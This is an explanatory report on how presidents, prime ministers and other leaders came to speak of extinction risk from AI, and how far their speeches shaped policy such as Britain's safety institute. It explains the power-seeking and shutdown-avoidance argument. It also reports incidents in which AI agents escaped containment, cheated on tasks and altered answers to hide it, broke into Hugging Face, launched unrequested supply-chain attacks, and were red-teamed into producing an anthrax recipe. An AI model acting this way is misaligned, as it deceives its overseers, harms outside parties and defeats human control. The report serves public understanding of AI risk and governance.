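# Extinction risk from AI in the speeches of national leaders, and its effect on policy

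## What is the extinction argument, and what counts as an effect?

The extinction argument is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently end human control, through its own actions or through misuse by people. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. For decades, mostly philosophers and AI researchers made the argument. Since 2023, some presidents, prime ministers and monarchs have voiced it too, a few bluntly and others in guarded terms, and several governments have adopted policies on advanced AI. It is hard to tell whether the speeches influenced the policies, because the leaders who speak about AI and the officials who draft rules on it often hear the same scientists and read the same news.

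### The argument in steps

The leading AI companies want to build systems that are better than people at most mental tasks. Some aim for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, says many of these companies hope to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

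The next step in the argument is that training can give a system goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing in goals line by line, and the reward can miss what they had in mind. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the argument as a whole but accepts this point, and Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives some examples. One simulated agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, picked up the goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. They may not notice the misalignment, because the inner workings of large models are still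 hard to interpret.

The last step in the argument is that a capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to hide the fault and resist shutdown. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to intervene, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The system would not need malice or feelings to act this way, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the belief that misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares the danger with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to escape the cleaners, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might.

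The standard formal version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would allow.
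2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
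6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of six probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Giving each premise a 60% chance produces a total just under 5%, while giving each 70% produces nearly 12%. Small differences of judgement at each step can therefore decide whether someone finds the danger remote or alarming. Under the sixth premise, people who survived but could not overrule the machines would have suffered the same catastrophe, so talk of "losing control" belongs to the extinction argument even when the speaker never mentions death.

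The other route is misuse, in which the AI obeys a user who wants to do harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Progress on loss of control does not solve this problem, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a terrorist, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether the two dangers form a dilemma. The evidence on misuse is mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult work by hand. Governments can address misuse with checks on users and laboratory supplies, while loss of control calls for ways to test what a system will do and to stop it.

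### Is the argument speculative?

Most critics accept that AI systems go wrong and that power is useful, but they consider the later steps of the argument speculation. Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help with many of Thorstad's personal goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI systems would want power badly enough to accept humanity's permanent defeat in order to get it.

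Some researchers have tried to prove part of the case mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between possible situations, each with a reward attached, and considered what happens when the rewards are swapped among the situations. They showed that at least as many of these rearrangements favour an action that keeps more options open as favour one that closes them off. Shutdown closes off nearly all options, so in this sense most reward schemes favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that counting rearrangements shows little about any particular agent. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime, but that doesn't mean the person is decent only by luck. Developers choose, though imperfectly, how they train a system, and resisting shutdown is far short of taking over the world.

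Politicians hear a simpler version, that the danger is distant and other harms are urgent. Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their time on nearer problems, and cited a remark credited to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Part of that case rested on a belief that progress had slowed, which has held up poorly. A year later, a United Nations scientific panel expected AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

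The usual reply to the objection is that uncertainty is not reassuring when the possible loss is human extinction, and that a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that critics such as Thorstad find the argument poorly supported but do not claim to have shown it false. Governments have given the subject a great deal of attention, including an international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and Thorstad replies that attention on that scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument".

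Since the summer of 2026 both sides have had a real case to argue over. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the scientific panel's view of the breach. In it, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent incidents a real-world preview of losing control. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's announcement, he said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered answers to hide it.

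In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) instead blame the same events on poor oversight by the company and want corporate liability law to deal with it. Both explanations can be right, since careless security is one of Bengio's three conditions. The breach is an observed example of the middle of the argument, the part about wrong goals and evasion, but it is little evidence for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that such failures will grow until humanity loses power for good. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

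### The CAIS statement

Leaders who want to cite someone on extinction have mostly had one sentence to quote. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 as its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories want the whole world to make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it does with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the statement's influence came from the people who signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Bill Gates also signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, among the signatories, and noted that leaders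 from Meta had not signed.

The organisers kept the statement to one sentence to open up discussion and to show how many experts shared the worry. The sentence does not explain how AI would kill everyone, so it covers both misuse and loss of control, and it proposes no law or institution. Two months earlier, the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, a request that a government can grant or refuse. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called for guardrails and new institutions in the press release, but the signatories signed only the sentence. A leader can therefore quote it without promising anything, and can later present almost any AI policy as a response to it.

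### Who counts as a leader

In this report, a leader is a serving head of state (a president, a monarch, the pope) or head of government (a prime minister or chancellor). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, also count, though neither governs a country. Kaljulaid does not count because she had left office by 2023.

These leaders differ in what they can do to act on a speech. A constitutional monarch such as the British king speaks publicly on policy with the agreement of ministers and cannot bring in a law or spend public money on a new institution. The king's words can draw attention, and they suggest what ministers are content for the public to hear. A prime minister can follow a speech with orders to officials, found a new office within an existing department, invite other governments to a summit, and put a bill before a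 parliament where the governing party usually has the votes to pass it. A Commission president has no national police or tax system to command but heads the body that, with few exceptions, has the sole right to propose EU laws. A sentence in a Commission president's speech can be the first public sign of a law that will bind companies in 27 countries if the European Parliament and the member governments agree to it.

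Other leaders have different powers. An American president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs Congress to pass a law. The UN Secretary-General can urge action and convene meetings, but the member states decide. For example, the General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create the scientific panel that later studied the Hugging Face breach.

### Four grades of wording

Leaders' statements range from the explicit to the merely cautious. The examples in the table are invented.

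| Grade | What the leader speaks of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extinction, by name | "Artificial intelligence could wipe out the human race." |
| 2 | An existential or catastrophic danger | "This technology is an existential threat, and we must treat it as one." |
| 3 | Losing control of AI | "We may build machines that we can no longer switch off." |
| 4 | Only serious risks or human oversight | "AI brings serious risks, and people must remain in charge of it." |

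A statement takes the grade of its strongest phrase. Grades 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. A leader who says that people may lose control has stated part of the extinction argument, because that is a claim about what could happen, whereas saying that people must keep control is only a demand. Carlsmith uses "existential" in the exact sense given above, but politicians also apply it to threats to an industry or a party, so its meaning has to be judged from the surrounding sentences. Some leaders mention extinction only as something that scientists fear. Those statements still belong in grade 1, with a note that the speaker was relying on someone else's authority.

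The grades describe a speech's wording, not the speaker's sincerity. A grade 4 speech by a leader with a bill ready may change policy more than a grade 1 speech by a leader without one.

### Four tests of effect

Two policies that come up often are safety institutes and compute thresholds. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

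Suppose a prime minister warns in June that AI could end human life, and the same government opens a safety institute in November. Four questions help decide whether the speech had an effect.

One test for an effect is whether the policy came after the speech, as the institute did. If the institute had opened in May, the speech could not have caused it. The test can rule out an effect but cannot do much more, because governments have been working on AI policy since 2023 and almost any measure will follow some speech.

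One test of whether a speech influenced a policy is whether the policy's own documents give the same reason. The relevant documents are an institute's founding paper and funding request, or the opening clauses of a law that set out its purpose. If they mention loss of control, the link is much stronger. If they discuss only fake videos and jobs, the speech and the policy have little in common beyond the subject of AI. The test can mislead in both directions, because officials sometimes borrow a leader's phrases to win support for a project they wanted anyway, and sometimes leave out "extinction" because it sounds alarming.

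A policy may already be under way when a leader gives a speech about it. If civil servants had been hiring staff for the institute since March, the June speech announced the policy or helped win support for it, but did not start it. The speech may still have had a smaller effect, such as a larger budget or an earlier opening. Comparing the plans from before June with the result in November would show whether it did.

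It helps to compare governments whose leaders spoke about extinction with those whose leaders did not. If a neighbouring country opened a similar institute that winter and its prime minister had never mentioned extinction, something other than speeches was probably behind both. This comparison is useful but rarely conclusive, because the neighbour may have copied the first country. Governments also share evidence. The countries at the 2023 summit commissioned a common scientific assessment, and 29 nations put forward advisers for the latest edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). A shock such as the Hugging Face breach also affects every government at once, including those whose leaders stay quiet.

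Even a policy that passes all four tests may owe less to the speech than it seems to. The adviser who persuaded the prime minister to give the warning in June may already have designed the institute, in which case the speech and the policy are both that adviser's work.

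## When did leaders begin to speak of extinction from AI?

Leaders began to speak seriously of extinction from AI in 2023. A few presidents and prime ministers had called AI a danger before then, but they mostly meant surveillance, jobs or rival states. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech in London six weeks later. Both were quoting other people, and Sunak immediately told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk.

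### Before 2023

None of the leaders who spoke about AI in these years treated extinction as a real prospect, and only one described it at all.

In October 2016 Barack Obama and Joi Ito, the director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave *WIRED* magazine an interview about AI. Obama thought that popular culture had shaped people's ideas of AI, while its everyday uses had spread without people noticing. The Washington Examiner reported in *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* that he wanted people to worry about the values and morality that go into the technology.

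Obama mentioned machines taking over the world, but said his national security team did not need to worry about that yet. He wanted them to think about hostile people using AI to break into important systems, and he joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. On wording alone, the remark reaches grade 3 because it describes a loss of control, but he raised the idea only to put it aside. His officials did the same that month, concluding in the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

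Vladimir Putin made his best-known remark on AI on 1 September 2017, when he told students in the Yaroslavl region that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He was speaking at an "open lesson" to mark the new school year. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took this translation from the state-funded broadcaster RT. The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) has nearly the same words, and also reports his view that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and his promise to share Russian know-how. The Kremlin published his opening remarks as *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (Putin, 2017), in which he talked about competition with countries that had more people and better technology than Russia, but he made the remark on AI later in the event.

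Both translations also include a warning about threats that are hard to predict, so the remark is grade 4. Putin was worried about one country using AI to dominate the rest, a scenario in which people still control the machines.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave his first address to the General Assembly on 19 September 2017. *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2017) covers seven threats and tests, starting with nuclear weapons. AI comes under the sixth, the dark side of innovation, between cyberwarfare and genetic engineering. Speaking in French, Guterres said that AI could greatly improve living conditions but could also dramatically affect labour markets and the fabric of society. He said such advances could do incalculable damage unless people handled them responsibly.

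The phrase "incalculable damage" covered hacking and gene editing as well as AI, and the only specific harm from AI that he mentioned was to jobs, so the speech is in grade 4. *Repair 'world in pieces' and create 'world at peace'*, the United Nations' own English summary, reduced the passage to "possible negative implications".

Boris Johnson used the most violent image, in a late-night speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019. He asked whether AI would mean helpful robots looking after the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race" (Johnson 2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*). The wording alone would be grade 1, but he was joking. He went on to wonder whether synthetic biology would bring "terrifying limbless chickens" to the table, and soon afterwards he rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" altogether.

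Boris Johnson's 2019 address to the UN was mainly about surveillance. UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) describes it as mainly about AI "run amok", which makes it sound closer to the extinction argument than it was. Johnson said that people had always controlled their tools and that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age", but his examples were personal data, voice assistants that listen in, and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or an operation. He invited governments to a summit in London the following year to agree on principles for new technology.

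Officials wrote the early text that comes closest to the argument. In September 2021 Johnson's government published the UK's *National AI Strategy*, and in a short passage on safety it promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and "non-aligned" means misaligned. The strategy does not describe what such a system might do, beyond "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world. The wording is therefore grade 4, although anyone who knew the literature would have recognised the argument behind it.

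The next paragraph of the strategy covered dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The practical commitment was modest. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work on long-term risks across departments, assess the government's technical expertise, and follow progress in the field more closely. Still, the idea had reached official policy two years before a British prime minister spoke about it in earnest.

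### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, all signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear among its prominent signatories.

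The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the letter. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and in any case to create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, require audits and make developers liable for harm.

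No government ordered a pause. A week after the letter came out, the British government published a white paper on regulating AI through existing regulators, an approach it called "pro-innovation".

At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75, announced that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives his age as one reason and a change of mind about digital intelligence as another. Hinton had believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he told *The New York Times*, as quoted in the Daily Times. He wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before they expanded it further, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’ where artificial intelligence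 begins*, reported that his worst case was AI starting to set its own goals, such as gaining power.

That worst case is instrumental convergence in plain language. Philosophers had been making the point for years, but Hinton was much harder to dismiss because his research underlies the systems that ministers were reading about in the newspapers.

Some of the pressure was aimed directly at the British government. Russell, who had advised Downing Street, told *The Times* that ministers preferred a light touch even though civil servants had warned that AI could create an existential threat. LBC reported the interview on 13 May in *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023).

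Eleven days later Sunak and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a joint statement, they listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They did not describe the existential threats or say how likely they were. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is mostly about guardrails, voluntary measures by the companies and better public services. The three company heads also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with initial funding of £100 million.

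Sunak put his name to the phrase "existential threats" six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so that statement cannot have introduced him to the idea. All three of his guests then signed the statement, and the press paid them particular attention. A typical headline, from DW, was *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

Sunak responded to the statement within a day or so, saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In early June, on his first trip to the White House as prime minister, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" and lawmakers as only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots.

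### Four speeches, July to October

Guterres was the next to use this language. In June he told reporters that the people who had designed generative AI were calling it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. On 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain, he said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Both times he attributed the claim to the developers. His own concerns were more about what people might do with AI, including terrorism, crime and its use alongside nuclear weapons. He called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control, and he welcomed the idea of a UN body for AI modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

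Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the pause letter, was blunter that day. He told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

On 13 September, von der Leyen spoke of extinction in her State of the Union address, the Commission president's annual speech to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She said in one sentence that AI would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help with climate change. Then she warned against underestimating "the very real threats" and read out the CAIS sentence, which she credited to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She did not explain how extinction might happen. She added that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

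After the quotation, she set out a general programme for AI under three headings: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, so the quotation gave her a new argument for an existing bill. Under governance, she proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts to study the risks and benefits of AI. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Under innovation, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models. Someone mainly worried about extinction would be unlikely to propose this, and it seems fair to read the quotation as a way of getting the chamber's attention for a programme that also had other purposes.

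Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, devoted part of his General Assembly speech on 22 September to AI, a few days after discussing it publicly with Musk in California. He listed its dangers in rising order, from damage to democracy, lost jobs, crime and hacking, through wars driven by AI, to the possibility that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He described this loss of control in his own voice, without citing any scientist, but qualified it with "perhaps". He wanted the leading nations to deal with the dangers quickly and together, and he also wanted Israel to be among the leaders in the technology.

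Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October, a week before his summit. His officials were already working on the summit's statement. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported on 19 October that he wanted the countries attending to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the easy speech would have been about opportunities, but that he would be honest about the risks. He began with chemical and biological weapons, followed by terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and came last to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He quoted the CAIS statement on extinction risk, then added that this was "not a risk that people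 need to be losing sleep over right now". He said he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

Sunak thought governments should act however unlikely the risks were, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious". Since many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves, he said, leaders had a responsibility to listen. This is the usual reply to the charge that these risks are speculative, but it doesn't settle how much governments should do about them. That day Sunak announced a safety institute, set out his plans for the summit, promised money for AI in medicine and computing, and ruled out a rush to regulate.

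The government published its own analysis alongside the speech, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak called this a highly unusual step. According to the IET, the professional body for engineers, the report covered harms to society, misuse and loss of control. Readers could therefore check that the worst case Sunak described had a basis in the government's analysis.

Like von der Leyen, Sunak cited the IPCC. He proposed "a truly global expert panel", with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to write a report on the state of AI science. Politicians who quote a claim they cannot check would naturally ask for such a panel.

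### The Bletchley Declaration

The AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration there. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

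The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The closest it comes to the rest of the extinction argument is the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This refers to loss of control, but in diplomatic language that a minister unfamiliar with the argument could sign without recognizing the reference.

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, discussed the text with members of Parliament a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which governments had previously disagreed about. He said the drafters had to keep it "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China. He also said big questions remained open, including about open-source models, which anybody can download and adapt and nobody can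 recall after release, and about how broadly to define safety. Bias and discrimination were on the agenda, and Clifford said he personally rejected dividing risks into short-term and long-term.

The summit also took up Sunak's proposal for a scientific report. Ministers from all 28 countries agreed to nominate experts, mostly academics from outside government, and Bengio agreed to chair the work.

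Guterres and Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, attended, but GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called Sunak's public interview with Musk the biggest celebrity draw. King Charles III sent a video message comparing the arrival of powerful AI with the discovery of electricity and the splitting of the atom. He asked governments to work together on its "significant risks" but did not say what they were. In December Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace was about AI. Writing about technology in general, he said it had given people some options that could threaten our survival, and he asked for a binding treaty on AI.

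| Date in 2023 | Statement | Grade | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak and three company heads | 2 | Nobody directly; they had "discussed" it |
| 18 July | Guterres, Security Council | 2 | AI's creators, as he reported them |
| 13 September | von der Leyen, European Parliament | 1 | Signatories of the CAIS statement |
| 22 September | Netanyahu, General Assembly | 3 | Netanyahu |
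| 26 October | Sunak, Royal Society | 1 | Signatories on extinction; Sunak on losing control |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 2 | 28 governments and the EU |
| 1 November | Charles III, video message | 4 | The king |
| December | Pope Francis, peace message | 2 | The pope, about technology in general |

The strongest words in the table are quotations. In the major speeches of 2023, no leader said in their own words that AI might kill everyone. Von der Leyen and Sunak used the word "extinction" only when quoting someone else. Speaking for themselves, Sunak and Netanyahu went no further than saying that machines might escape human control.

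### How the argument reached Downing Street

The CAIS statement is more likely to have sped up the government's plans and given Sunak something to quote than to have changed his mind. He announced the summit about a week after the statement, which lends some support to a commentator on the media-law blog Inforrm, who wrote in 2023 that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him into action. But the government had already created the taskforce in April and met the company heads in May. Its strategy had also mentioned non-aligned AI, and if Russell was right, civil servants had been warning ministers as well.

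The people around Rishi Sunak changed during the same months. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* asking for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down. He meant a system that learns and develops without supervision, and he thought it might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. In June, two months after the essay appeared, the government made him chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, so ministers must have known his views. By then Downing Street either thought the extinction argument deserved a hearing or was willing to appoint someone who did.

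Hogarth recruited others who took the argument seriously. In September the taskforce announced an advisory board that included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. Both worried about AI pursuing its own goals. The board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, whose jobs involved threats from terrorists and hostile states.

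Clifford was closer to the second group. He ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. In June 2023, while helping to set up the taskforce, he said in a television interview that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within about two years. Newspapers ran alarming headlines, and he replied that they had lost the nuance. He had stressed the dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

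In November, Clifford gave the committee his fullest account of the evidence. He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the models due in 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times as much investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment had so far produced more capable systems, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do, and the companies would make it available to almost anyone. He therefore described summer 2023 as "the calm before the storm", and the government wanted to hold a summit before the new models arrived.

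This is a reasonable argument for testing new models quickly, but it is weak evidence of extinction risk. It rests on a rumoured price and an investor's forecast, and it supports only the first part of the case for extinction risk, that capabilities would rise unpredictably. Clifford considered the risk from the models of the day relatively low. When asked what "safety" meant, he first described powerful capabilities in the hands of people who wish others harm, and then "more catastrophic risks" from handing more of society over to AI systems. Sunak had listed the dangers in much the same order at the Royal Society, with weapons near the top and loss of control at the end.

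Unlike the advisers, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could testify as people building the systems. Sunak openly relied on their testimony when he said that leaders had to act because the developers themselves were giving the warning. He also knew this testimony had a weakness, because nobody outside the companies was testing the models, and he did not want to leave them "marking their own homework".

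Clifford thought OpenAI had been responsible in testing GPT-4 for about six months before release, mostly with its own staff. But he said a private company does not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them. OpenAI had also faced little competition in chatbots, and with competitors now close behind, it would lose customers with each further month of testing. Downing Street had taken much of its case for worrying about AI from three companies, and it now wanted a way to check their claims.

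## Did the speeches of 2023 create the safety institutes?

On 26 October 2023, in the same speech in which he quoted the CAIS statement on extinction, Sunak announced an institute that would test AI models to check the companies' claims. Most of the institute already existed. The government had announced £100 million for its forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, a month before the CAIS statement came out, and had given different reasons for the money. The extinction argument was probably a major reason the taskforce became a testing body, but it had this effect mainly in private, over the summer of 2023. The best-known speeches came too late to have much influence on the change.

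### What a safety institute does

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spend part of their time attacking chatbots as a criminal might, to see how easily users can get past the safeguards. In spring 2026, some of them sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They report findings like this to the chatbot's developer so it can fix the model.

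AISI also measures what models can do on their own. Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

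Those exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many in sequence, so AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling it completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts out of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

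The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but AISI could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

The result is also evidence only of ability. The testers told the model to attack, so the result bears on misuse but doesn't show whether a model would attack unprompted. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations, carrying out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) that nobody had asked for, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. During a routine cyber test in 2026, agents that AISI was running took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined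 why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and it tightened the security of its own testing.

AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model. Ministers set that limit at the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

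### The money came first

The taskforce grew out of a worry about falling behind. In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, drafted a memo on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* urged ministers to build a "national and sovereign" capability, because otherwise Britain risked giving foreign companies control of a strategic technology. It discussed dangers such as disinformation from hostile states, hacking, and bias, but did not mention losing control of AI.

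The government announced the taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its security and foreign policy, and on 24 April Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave it £100 million. It was modelled on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Sunak talked about growth, better-paid jobs and healthcare. Donelan said the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

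The taskforce's purpose changed over the next five months. In June, three weeks after meeting the three company heads, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that he also spoke there of "the most extreme risks of all". When he made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce that month, he said the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to see that AI developed safely, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament.

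In April the £100 million was money for infrastructure and procurement, but by the time Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in October, he was describing it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

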